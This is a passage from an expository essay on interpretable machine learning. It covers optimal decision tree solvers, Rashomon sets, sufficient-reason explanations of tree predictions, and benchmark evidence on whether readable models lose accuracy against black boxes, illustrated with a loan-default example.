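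Numerical features make the problem much larger, because every gap between two neighbouring values is a possible question. In Lin and colleagues' datasets, 22 features from the rearrest data became 647 yes-or-no features, and 23 features of credit applicants became 1,407. Some earlier solvers saved time by never placing a threshold between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. This shortcut can reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the best tree is 93.5% accurate without it and 92.2% accurate with it. They say GOSDT, which can run without the shortcut, handles tens of thousands of cases easily but works best with a small or medium number of features.

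Several later programs gain speed by weakening the guarantee. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses another model, which can be a black box such as a set of many trees, to guess how many mistakes are unavoidable. The solver assumes that a small tree won't correctly classify cases that the other model gets wrong. If the guess is too high, the solver may throw away the best tree. The program in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) searches the top of the tree thoroughly and fills in the lower levels greedily, on the reasoning that poor choices near the top do the most damage.

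Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, present one program that keeps the guarantee of optimality and one that relaxes it. The first merges identical training records and stores the number of copies of each. With ten yes-or-no features and two outcomes, there can be at most 2,048 distinct records, even for a million applicants. Merging doesn't change which tree is best, and on five datasets it made an existing solver up to 121 times faster. The second program considers a limited set of features at a time and keeps revising the set. Each tree it certifies is optimal for the current set, but a tree that uses other features may be better.

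Xi He doubts that all the solvers described as optimal really find the best tree. He argues that researchers often prove their rules for discarding trees are sound without defining exactly which trees the program should search or proving that it covers them all. He ran two published solvers that were supposed to solve the same problem, and their scores differed by more than rounding error could explain. He suspects that the older one, from 2022, misses some trees. He is promoting a rival framework, but his practical warning is sound. Anyone can check a tree's error by running it on the data, but they have to trust the solver to conclude that the tree is optimal.

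### Does the best tree on old cases predict new ones?

A tree with the best score on its training data could still have been lucky. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this luck can cost. Their main result for regression trees concerns excess error, the average squared error beyond what the best possible prediction rule would make. If the fitted tree has the lowest training error of all trees with at most L leaves, then

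√(excess error) ≤ √E_L + C·√((M + K)²·(L·log(nd) + u)/n)

E_L is the excess error of the best L-leaf tree that could be chosen with perfect knowledge. The second term accounts for the error added by learning from n cases with d features. M limits how large the true averages can be, K measures the noise, C is a fixed constant, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵘ.

The term L·log(nd) comes from counting trees. Each additional leaf requires one cut, which can use any of d features and at most n values of that feature, so there are at most (nd)ᴸ ways to divide the data. With more ways to divide the data, it is more likely that one fits well by accident, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of ways. If the best divisions were known in advance and only the predictions had to be estimated, the estimation error would be roughly proportional to L/n. Having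 to find the divisions multiplies that error by about log(nd), which is about 12 for 10,000 cases and 20 features.

The theorem assumes that the cases are independent and extreme noise is rare, but it allows any distribution of features and any tree shape. If L is fixed to keep the tree readable, quadrupling the number of cases halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If no four-leaf tree can describe how people default, more data won't fix that. Because the theorem gives no value for C and doesn't cover greedy trees, a lender can't use it to estimate how much accuracy an optimal solver would add.

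### Asking richer questions

Another way to shrink a tree is to let each question make a more complex split. An ordinary question compares one feature with one threshold, so a tree needs two questions to pick out applicants between the ages of 25 and 60. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, let one question divide a feature's values in any pattern, which the reader sees as a plot. In their toy example, two such questions replace six ordinary ones. They also prove that the reduction in the number of questions has no upper limit, because a feature whose effect keeps switching back and forth needs a new ordinary question for each switch.

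The reader pays for this inside each question. "Is the applicant between 25 and 60?" is still easy to understand. A plot that sends people aged 25 to 31, 38 to 44 and over 60 down the same branch is easy to follow but hard to make sense of, and the pattern may be noise. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, therefore limit the number of points where the answer may switch and minimise

number of mistakes + λ for each question + α for each switch

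Under this formula, one question about the range from 25 to 60 adds a penalty of λ + 2α, while two ordinary questions add 2λ + 2α. The single question always has the smaller penalty, which reflects an assumption that people would rather read one question with two thresholds than two questions with one each. Upadhya and Cohen report higher accuracy than leading tree methods on 24 datasets. To keep the search manageable, their program considers only some of the possible switching points at each question.

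Oblique trees split on weighted sums of features, such as whether 0.4 times an applicant's debt ratio plus 0.3 times her missed payments exceeds 1. A person can plot the dividing line for a split on two features, but a split on ten is as hard to read as a whole linear model, even if the tree has very few leaves.

### When many trees fit equally well

An optimal tree can still be unstable. Suppose that, among 1,000 loan applicants, one four-leaf tree makes 200 mistakes and another makes 201, so the solver returns the first. Without the records of two applicants whom only the first tree classified correctly, the solver would have returned the second. The two trees may begin with different questions and look nothing alike.

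Near-ties like this are easy to produce. Hu and colleagues prove that if two trees differ in only one question, and the two versions of that question send all but a share ω of the cases the same way, the trees' scores differ by at most ω. For example, if 990 of 1,000 applicants get the same answer whether the threshold for debt is 40% or 41% of income, swapping the thresholds changes the score by at most 0.01. Closely correlated features can replace each other in the same way, so a good tree usually has many similar trees that are nearly as good.

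The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as a percentage of the best score. If the best score is 0.24 and the margin is 5%, the set contains every tree that scores 0.252 or lower.

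A solver can list these trees by using the margin to limit the scores of their subtrees. Suppose the margin allows a total score of up to 0.252 and, after a first question about debt, the best subtrees score 0.10 for low-debt applicants and 0.14 for high-debt applicants. They total 0.24, which is 0.012 below the limit. The solver uses the same method one level down to list every low-debt subtree that scores up to 0.112 and every high-debt subtree that scores up to 0.152, then keeps the pairs that total 0.252 or less. If the best subtrees after another first question score 0.13 each, they total 0.26, so the solver skips every tree that starts with that question. The set can grow quickly, since 30 subtrees on one side and 40 on the other can form up to 1,200 trees.

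Babbar and colleagues apply this approach to trees in which higher-risk leaves must come earlier along any path, so that a doctor can identify the patients at highest risk after only a few questions. Listing these trees is harder because a leaf on one side of a question limits how high the risks on the other side may be, so the solver can no longer treat the two sides separately. They argue that a full list also helps the experts who have to approve a model. A doctor who objects to a question in one tree can look through the list for a tree that avoids the problem, instead of waiting for an analyst to fit another tree that she may also object to.

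The Rashomon set limits what a reader can learn from a single tree. Some trees in the set differ only in the order of their questions, but others make different decisions. If two trees are each wrong about 20% of applicants and their mistakes never overlap, they make different decisions for 40% of applicants. An applicant could follow her path to a refusal and find every step correct, even though another tree with the same accuracy might have approved her.

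She could then reasonably ask why the lender chose this tree. The lender could look for the most readable tree, as Rudin suggests, or for a fairer one, as Vidal and Ferry point out. But it could also pick the one that suits its own interests, and publishing only the chosen tree would not reveal this. An auditor with the training data could list the alternatives and check whether a tree with nearly the same score would have refused fewer people in a particular group.

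## Whether a tree explains its own predictions

An applicant who is refused a loan can follow her path through the lender's tree and see every test that led to the refusal. Many people treat that path as the explanation of the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trace this view back at least to Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability. They object that a path may include conditions, sometimes a great many, that have no bearing on the prediction.

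One of their examples uses a textbook dataset about whether the weather suits tennis. An optimal-tree program produced a tree that tests humidity at the top and the outlook below it. On a humid, overcast day, the path consists of "high humidity" and "overcast". But the tree makes the same prediction for every overcast day, so the humidity is irrelevant.

### What counts as a sufficient reason

Let f be the model, v the input and E a set of features. The values that v has on E are a sufficient reason for the prediction f(v) if

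1. f(x) = f(v) for every possible input x that has the same values as v on E, and
2. the first condition fails if one removes any feature from E.

A sufficient reason is also called a "PI-explanation" or an "abductive explanation". The second condition means only that nothing in the set is superfluous, so a different sufficient reason for the same prediction may be shorter.

In the four-leaf loan tree, the applicant with low debts, a missed payment and eight years in her job reaches a leaf that predicts default. Her path has two conditions, low debts and a missed payment. Neither is enough alone, because the tree predicts "repay" for some applicants with low debts and for some with a missed payment. Her path is therefore a sufficient reason, and so are the other three paths in the tree.

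Suppose she has been in the job for three years instead of eight. Her path stays the same, but the missed payment and the short time in the job together are now a second sufficient reason. Anyone with both gets "default", because the missed payment leads to that prediction if debts are low and the short time in the job leads to it if they are high. No path in the tree consists of these two conditions. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish between reasons that use only the conditions on the path and reasons that may use anything in the input.

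### Long paths with short reasons

Rudin's imaginary lender has hundreds of possible grounds for refusal. Its rule is "refuse if x₁ or x₂ or … or xₙ", where x₁ to xₙ are the possible problems, and a tree can check them one after another.

```
x₁?
├── Yes: REFUSE
└── No:  x₂?
         ├── Yes: REFUSE
         └── No:  … and so on to xₙ?
                    ├── Yes: REFUSE
                    └── No:  ACCEPT
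```

An applicant whose only problem is xₙ answers no to the first n − 1 questions and yes to the last, so her path has n conditions. But xₙ alone guarantees the refusal, so if n is 100, 99 of the conditions on her path are unnecessary.

Putting xₙ first would shorten her path but leave someone else with a long one. Any correct tree has to check an applicant with no problems for all n of them, because a problem it skipped might be present. An applicant who has only the last problem checked gives the same answers up to the final question, so his path has n conditions too. Every tree for this rule therefore has at least one path like this.

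Izza and colleagues describe the version with two features. Their general proof uses a different rule, which groups the features in pairs:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or … or (xₙ₋₁ and xₙ)

With four features, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 follows a path that tests all four, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to determine the prediction. With n features, the path can have n conditions even when two of them are enough. Removing any question from the four-feature tree would make some prediction wrong, so the long path doesn't mean the program grew the tree badly.

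Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that even a tree of the smallest possible size can have arbitrarily many superfluous conditions on a path. They also prove that trees with no superfluous conditions can represent only a very restricted class of functions. They think such functions are unlikely to arise in practice. The loan tree represents one, but it is an invented example with only four leaves.

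### How common redundant paths are

In the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. They used an optimal-tree program from the company Interpretable AI, with tree depth limited to six, and an older program, ITI, with pruning. They called a path redundant if it had at least one superfluous condition.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average over datasets | 32.1% | 46.9% |
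| Possible inputs that follow a redundant path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Lending data: paths in the tree | 23 | 254 |
| Lending data: redundant paths | 73% | 69% |
| COMPAS data: redundant paths | 17% | 66% |

The second row weights every possible combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real person has, so it doesn't show how many people would get a redundant path. The results also varied widely, and the Interpretable AI tree for one dataset of handwritten digits had no redundant paths among its 61.

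The redundancy was usually modest. In both trees for the lending data, about a quarter of the conditions on a redundant path were unnecessary on average, so a path of six conditions would shrink to four or five. But on the worst path in the larger tree, three quarters were unnecessary.

### Removing the superfluous conditions

A program can find a sufficient reason quickly by looking at the paths that end in the other prediction. A set of conditions guarantees "yes" if it contradicts every path to "no". The program starts with all the conditions on the input's own path and removes them one at a time. If the remaining conditions still contradict every path to "no", the removed condition was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back.

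The four-feature tree has four paths to "no":

- x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0
- x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0
- x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0
- x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0

The input follows the path x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1. The program must keep x₄ = 1, because dropping it would make the fourth path to "no" possible, and x₃ = 1, because dropping it would make the third path possible. It can drop x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, because x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 together rule out all four paths to "no". The sufficient reason is therefore x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1.

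The time this takes for one path grows at most with the square of the tree's size. On a laptop, Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds for a whole tree from Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for one from ITI.

The result may depend on the order in which the program tries the conditions, and it isn't always the shortest reason, which is much harder to find.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

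*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* compares three kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about their predictions. All features are yes-or-no facts. The first is the free binary decision diagram, a tree-like model whose branches can merge and which never tests the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees that never repeat a feature on a path are a special case. The second is the perceptron, a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The third is a neural network with several layers. In this paper, a set of feature values counts as "sufficient" if it guarantees the prediction, even if some of the values are superfluous.

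| Question | Tree-like diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are k or fewer of the input's values sufficient? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of values sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If some values are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

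"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are hard in the same sense as finding an optimal tree. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P is a class of counting problems, and researchers consider the hardest of these even harder.

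Tree-like diagrams do better than multilayer networks on all four questions. Against perceptrons they win one, lose one and draw two.

Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, but it is easy for a perceptron because one can rank the features by how much they contribute to the prediction. The earlier point score predicts default at 3 points or more, and an applicant with high debts (2 points), a missed payment (2) and a short time in the job (1) scores 5. The largest contribution alone gives only 2 points, and the two largest give 4, so the shortest reason has two features. Ranking doesn't work for a tree, because a feature may matter on one branch and not on another.

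Counting is easier with a tree than with a perceptron because a program can add up the tree's leaves. In the loan tree, someone with a missed payment can have four combinations of debt and job tenure, three of which lead to "default". For a perceptron, the program has to count all the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. This is hard only if the weights are long numbers, and it is easy with small whole-number points, as on an index card.

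These results describe the worst case, as the paper acknowledges, and small models of any class may be easy to explain. With 20 features there are about a million sets to try, and a computer can easily check them all. Measuring difficulty against the size of the model also favors trees, because a fast method for trees is less impressive when the tree is much larger than a network for the same rule. Extending the paired rule from four features to 20 increases the tree from 7 leaves to 2,047, whereas a network needs only ten hidden units, one for each pair.

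### Different trees for the same function

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a steady income and no missed payments. One tree could check income first and another could check payments first. The two trees would always make the same predictions, which *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls predictive equivalence. But an applicant who fails both tests would follow a different path in each tree. Her path in the first would include only the income check, and her path in the second only the payments check.

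The order of the questions also matters when data is missing. If her income is missing from the file but she has missed a payment, a person following the first tree gets stuck at the root, while the second tree leads immediately to a refusal. The order also distorts a common measure of a feature's importance, the total reduction in Gini impurity from questions about it. If half the applicants pass each test, independently of the other, the first question reduces impurity from 0.375 to 0.25 and the second reduces it to zero. Whichever feature is tested second therefore looks twice as important as the other.

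McTavish and colleagues remove the order of the tests by turning the tree into a logical formula. They join the conditions on each path to "yes" with "and", then join the paths with "or". They shorten this formula with the Quine–McCluskey method from the 1950s, and build and shorten a second formula for the paths to "no". The formulas make the same predictions as the tree, have no superfluous conditions, and give an answer whenever the known values are enough to determine it. On four datasets in which each value had a 50% chance of being missing, the formulas gave predictions for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's path did.

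The formulas also show how many of the nearly optimal trees in a Rashomon set represent different functions. For the COMPAS data, an average of 12,785 trees of depth three or less represented only 2,135 different functions. Much of the repetition was trivial, since 3,913 trees remained after removing those whose final question led to the same prediction either way. Still, an auditor who counted trees would greatly overestimate how many different sets of decisions the lender could have made.

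Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept the aim but criticise the method. They construct trees for which the number of sufficient reasons grows exponentially, as does the work of shortening the formula. On a tree with only 45 nodes, they stopped the standard software after almost 42 hours. They designed these trees to be difficult, and they are very different from the depth-three trees in the experiments by McTavish and colleagues, who expected their method to be efficient when a tree has few leaves.

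Another criticism is that the program might wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ, because a function can have several equally short formulas and the program might produce a different one for each tree. McTavish and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the program sort its intermediate results and always make the same choices. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree that the method is correct under these conditions, but they doubt that ordinary software guarantees the same choices every time.

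Their alternative, which needs no formula, compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different prediction. If an input could follow both paths, the trees disagree about it, and if no such input exists, they are equivalent. The comparison took 3.7 seconds for two trees with 1,203 nodes each.

### Whether redundancy makes trees unreadable

Izza and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that if interpretability means having succinct explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. Their proofs support this for paths, but the claim does not address simulatability, Lipton's test of whether a person can work through the model. A path with superfluous conditions still accurately records how the tree reached its prediction. A loan officer checking that a colleague applied the tree correctly needs the whole record, but a doctor may find the extra conditions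 distract from the symptoms that matter.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that equivalent trees have exactly the same sufficient reasons, which separates these two needs more sharply. Their proof depends only on what the models predict, so it also applies to a tree and a black box that always agree. Short reasons are therefore not an advantage specific to trees. The advantage of a tree is that people can see how it works and a program can find a reason quickly.

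A defender of trees can point out that the superfluous conditions are easy to remove and that, unlike an explanation from LIME, the shortened reason holds for every possible input. The applicant can check it herself in a small tree by comparing it with the paths to the other prediction, whereas even checking a proposed reason may be infeasible for a large neural network. McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, also argue that the whole tree remains readable after it is converted to a formula. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that a model that is interpretable by design may still need a second procedure to explain its predictions.

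A sufficient reason also leaves out some of what the tree shows. The loan tree refuses the applicant with eight years in her job because she has low debts and a missed payment. That reason is correct, but it is odd for low debts to count against her. The other branch shows that the tree would approve her if her debts rose above 40% of her income, which looks like a fault in the model.

A prediction may also have many sufficient reasons. In the 45-node tree, one input has at least 128. A lender that keeps its tree secret could disclose whichever reason is hardest to dispute. If the tree is published, the applicant's lawyer can find the others.

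A sufficient reason also doesn't tell people what to change. Suppose the lender that checks for 100 possible problems refuses an applicant who has the third and the eightieth. Her path stops at the third, which is a sufficient reason, but she would still be refused after fixing it. To find out what she needs to change, she has to check her record against all 100 conditions on the one path that ends in "accept".

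## Measured accuracy of readable and opaque models

An applicant gains little from being able to check a loan refusal if the readable model wrongly refuses more people. Rudin thinks lenders with tabular data rarely have to choose between readability and accuracy, while Lipton worried that hospitals would have to. Researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, but many have assumed that the loss is large.

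### A chart without data

When DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for research on explainable AI, it published a chart in which methods that predict better are harder to explain. Rudin objects that neither axis has a scale and that the chart isn't based on data. She also asks which algorithms an experiment would have to compare to produce it, since it would hardly be fair to match CART, from 1984, against a deep neural network from 2018. Anyone can also create an artificial trade-off between accuracy and explainability by removing parts of a complicated model until it predicts worse.

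Her own evidence comes from the project on New York's electrical grid. When the data stayed fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading the models, correcting the data and training again, and the most accurate models it found were sparse. Readability therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but this is one project, described by a member of the team, and it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

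In 1993 Robert Holte found that rules based on a single feature were only slightly less accurate than decision trees on most of 16 widely used datasets. Breiman was less optimistic about readable models in 2001. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and his own random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose "power" means improvement over always predicting the most common outcome. If that baseline is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's improvement is wrong 12% of the time. Whether two more mistakes per hundred cases are acceptable depends on their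 consequences.

### Sixteen readable methods compared

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of readable models. They tested sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification. This total counts four kinds of model twice, including decision trees and explainable boosting machines, because they can do both. The data were 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and 79 with two classes, all from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. They left out artificial datasets, many of which come from exact physics equations and would have favoured methods that search for formulas.

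In each of four rounds, half of a dataset served for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing. Billa and colleagues retrained each model on the first three quarters before testing it, and took the median of the four test scores. For regression, the score was R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. For classification, it was

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

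where an alarm is a prediction of the class of interest, such as default. A lender can't get a good F1 score by predicting that everyone will repay, even if defaults are rare.

They ranked the methods on every dataset, then used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than chance would explain and a Nemenyi test to find which pairs differed. Because ranks don't show how much better one method scored than another, they also compared the scores themselves with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, corrected for multiple comparisons.

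For regression, explainable boosting machines had the best average rank. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks. Single trees and ordinary linear models were in the last group. The boosting machines' lead over symbolic regression was not significant in the Wilcoxon test, so a short formula may predict about as well as a full set of curves.

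The ranking was much less clear for classification. Explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which method would win from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how much the classes overlap. This generally worked for regression but failed for classification. A lender predicting whether borrowers will default therefore has to try several readable methods on its own data.

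They also tested the models under changed conditions. For regression, they trained on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested on the remaining quarter. Explainable boosting machines, symbolic regression and the neural additive model still ranked highest, but trees fell in the ranking, probably partly because a regression tree predicts averages of its training cases. If the largest loss in those cases was $5,000, the tree can't predict a larger one.

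### Small optimal trees and large greedy ones

The classification tests included greedy trees and GOSDT, the solver for optimal trees. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than the greedy trees and were slightly less accurate, and they took about a hundred times as long to train.

The "optimal" trees were less accurate, but they were optimal for a score that penalizes each leaf. Billa and colleagues varied this penalty from 0.01 to 0.2, so even at the lowest setting an extra leaf had to correct more than 1% of the training cases to improve the score. The greedy trees had no such penalty and could be up to six questions deep, which allows 64 leaves.

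The penalty matters most when one outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of applicants default. A single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone scores 0.02 for its errors plus 0.01 for the leaf, or 0.03. The penalty for three leaves is also 0.03, so even a perfect tree with three leaves can't beat the single leaf. The solver therefore gains nothing from more than one split, and if no single split separates enough of the defaulters, it will return the single leaf, which has an F1 score of zero. This fits with the finding that GOSDT was unusually sensitive to class imbalance. The small loss of accuracy could come from these settings rather than from any limit on what small trees can do.

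Billa and colleagues conclude that modern readable methods can be competitive, but they compared these methods only with each other. Their rankings would have been the same even if a random forest had beaten all of them by ten points on every dataset. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model requires comparing it with a black-box model.

### Small trees against black boxes

*AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), from the business school INSEAD, reports that a more explainable model could be used "70% of the time" without sacrificing accuracy. The detailed results of the underlying study are less favourable to readable models than this figure suggests.

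The researchers used 90 two-class datasets from the Penn collection, some of them simulated. The readable models were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regression, each limited to about seven parts, such as leaves or coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which can separate classes with curved boundaries. The researchers also counted unrestricted versions of the readable models as black boxes if they grew to more than 50 parts.

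Across the 90 datasets, each of the three main black boxes had significantly better F1 scores than each of the small readable models, including the single tree. On 62 of the datasets, or about 69%, the best black box for that dataset beat the best readable model.

The two percentages could both be correct if the 70% includes cases where the loss was very small, or if it refers to accuracy rather than F1. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a longer account of the same work, gives "almost 70 percent" but doesn't explain how small a loss must be to count as none, so the 69% is easier to interpret.

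The size of the accuracy gap also varied, which a count of wins doesn't show. The gap was small on most datasets, but the opaque models were far more accurate on a few and the readable models were far more accurate on a few others. An average would therefore be a poor guide for a particular lender, which could easily find no gap or a serious one.

The researchers picked the best model in each group by its test score, which favours the black boxes because there were more of them. But the black boxes didn't include boosted trees, which are often among the strongest methods for tabular data, and this omission favours the readable models.

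The researchers also trained small readable models on the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. These models did slightly better on average than readable models trained in the normal way, possibly because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. The improvement was clearest on datasets where a black box had been more accurate than the readable models. Some of the improvement may have come from two extra methods that the researchers trained only on the black box's predictions.

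Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations doesn't apply if a lender uses a black box to help produce a readable stand-in and then makes its decisions with the stand-in. The lender can discard the black box.

A small gap in accuracy can affect many people. INSEAD Knowledge mentions an earlier model of loan default that was simple enough for an average bank customer to understand and just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box. If that figure is in percentage points, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make up to 1,000 more mistakes with the simple model. The lender would have to decide whether being able to find and correct mistakes is worth making that many more.

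### Additive models against black boxes

The case against a trade-off is stronger for additive models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their search for good settings took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data, meaning that a more accurate model need not be less readable. The two groups could still differ in accuracy on individual datasets.

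Much of the other evidence comes from small studies. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, identified 143 papers that compared these two kinds of model on real tabular data, using 430 datasets in total, or about three per paper. Three datasets can help someone choose a model for those problems but are too few to show how often the two differ in accuracy.

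The results for additive models don't carry over to small trees. Explainable boosting machines outperformed single trees in both parts of the study by Billa and colleagues, with a clearer lead in regression. Additive models are also harder to take in at once. A five-leaf tree has four questions and fits on an index card, while an additive model with 20 features has 20 curves and perhaps a few plots for pairs of features. A loan officer could read 20 values off the curves and add them up, but she would need a book of charts to do it.

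People also disagree about which of the two is more readable. Kruschel and colleagues judged readability by examining the models' visual output. Billa and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that these criteria gave decision trees a low rating. So when someone claims that a model can be readable without losing accuracy, it matters whether they mean a model with a handful of rules or one with dozens of plots.

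### Newer black boxes

Opaque models have also improved. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a neural network already trained on a very large number of tables. A lender can give it a table of past applicants with known outcomes, along with new applicants, and it predicts the new applicants' outcomes without further training. Its predictions depend on both the network and the whole table of past applicants, so nobody can read the model as they would a small tree.

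These models can be cheap to run. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, ran several of them on rented graphics processors. TabPFN-3.5 averaged 4.3 seconds per round of testing and cost $0.68 for the whole benchmark, while TabFM averaged 173.6 seconds and cost about $27. These prices are unlikely to stop a lender from trying one.

The speed and price of such a model don't show how much more accurate it would be than a readable one. The study publicised by INSEAD included neither tabular foundation models nor boosted trees among its black boxes, so its results may understate the accuracy gap that a lender would find in 2026.

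### Why a simple accurate model might exist

A benchmark can compare only models that someone has trained, so when a black box scores highest, an equally accurate simple model may exist that nobody has found. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) try to show when such a model is likely to exist.

Their argument uses the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given kind that belong to the Rashomon set. If the ratio is 1%, one in a hundred models is nearly as good as the best.

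Now suppose that N simple models are scattered among the complicated ones like a random sample. If r is the Rashomon ratio, the chance that at least one simple model is in the Rashomon set is at least

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 8,000 trees of depth one or two. If r is 0.06%, the chance that at least one of them is nearly as good as the best complicated model is about 99%. If r is a hundred times smaller, the chance is only about 5%. (A table in the 2019 paper makes the requirement look much weaker than this. For 1,000 simple models it lists a ratio about 100,000 times smaller than the paper's own formula gives, which is 0.53%.)

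The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the simple trees are a random sample, which Semenova and colleagues call artificial. Simple trees resemble one another because each uses only a few features. If default depends on a combination of twelve facts, all 8,000 shallow trees may fail, even if many complicated models succeed.

They therefore give a second version, which assumes that the error changes smoothly as the model changes and that every complicated model has a simple one close to it. A Rashomon set that is wide enough must then contain a simple model. This version is more realistic for some kinds of model, but its conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. Someone who doubts that a short tree can come close to a large neural network will doubt that assumption too.

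Both versions also depend on how models would perform on all future cases, which nobody can measure. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing several very different methods. If the methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a readable model makes sense. An analyst can make this comparison in an afternoon, before starting a slow search for an optimal tree.

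They also measured how the ratio changes as models become more complicated, using 38 classification and 14 regression datasets. For classification, they raised the limit on tree depth. At first, training error fell while the ratio stayed about the same or rose. Beyond a certain depth, the error barely changed but the ratio fell, because most of the additional trees were bad. The same pattern appeared in all 52 datasets, with polynomials replacing trees for regression. The turning point is often a good place to stop adding complexity.

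### How noise favours simpler models

Rudin has more recently claimed that noisy problems, such as predicting loan default, rarely involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This claim rests partly on *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

The argument is that noise makes a model's errors more variable, so its performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to new cases. The analyst sees this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of these simpler models are nearly as good as the best of them, so the analyst may be able to find one that is simpler still.

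An example shows how the first step works. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of applicants, and random events then reverse 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong when it made a mistake and the outcome stayed the same, or when it was right and the outcome changed:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26

If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the variance is the error rate times the share of correct predictions. When the error rate rises from 10% to 26%, the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In the formula that Semenova and colleagues use for the second step, the main term grows with the square root of the variance, so the possible gap between training error and true error grows by nearly half.

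They proved the first step for outcomes that flip independently with a probability below one half, and extended the proof to cases where some groups have noisier outcomes than others. For the third step, they added noise to four real datasets and found that the CART tree depth chosen by cross-validation fell as the noise increased. For the fourth, they found larger Rashomon ratios among simpler models on 19 datasets, and proved that shallower trees have larger ratios under certain assumptions.

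This explains why a shallow tree may beat a deep one on noisy data. It is a weaker argument against other black boxes, because a random forest also reduces the effect of noise while remaining unreadable. The simpler model must also be simple enough to read. If noise led an analyst to cut a tree from 5,000 leaves to 500, a loan officer still couldn't use it.

The study publicised by INSEAD gives the argument some separate support. Both kinds of model did worse on datasets with more noise or irrelevant information, but the black boxes lost more accuracy, so the gap between the best black box and the best readable model tended to be smaller.

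### What these benchmarks leave out

All these comparisons use tables whose columns usually represent something meaningful, such as income or age. An X-ray pixel means nothing by itself, so a model built from a few questions about pixels is unlikely to be accurate or readable. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as image-based diagnosis.

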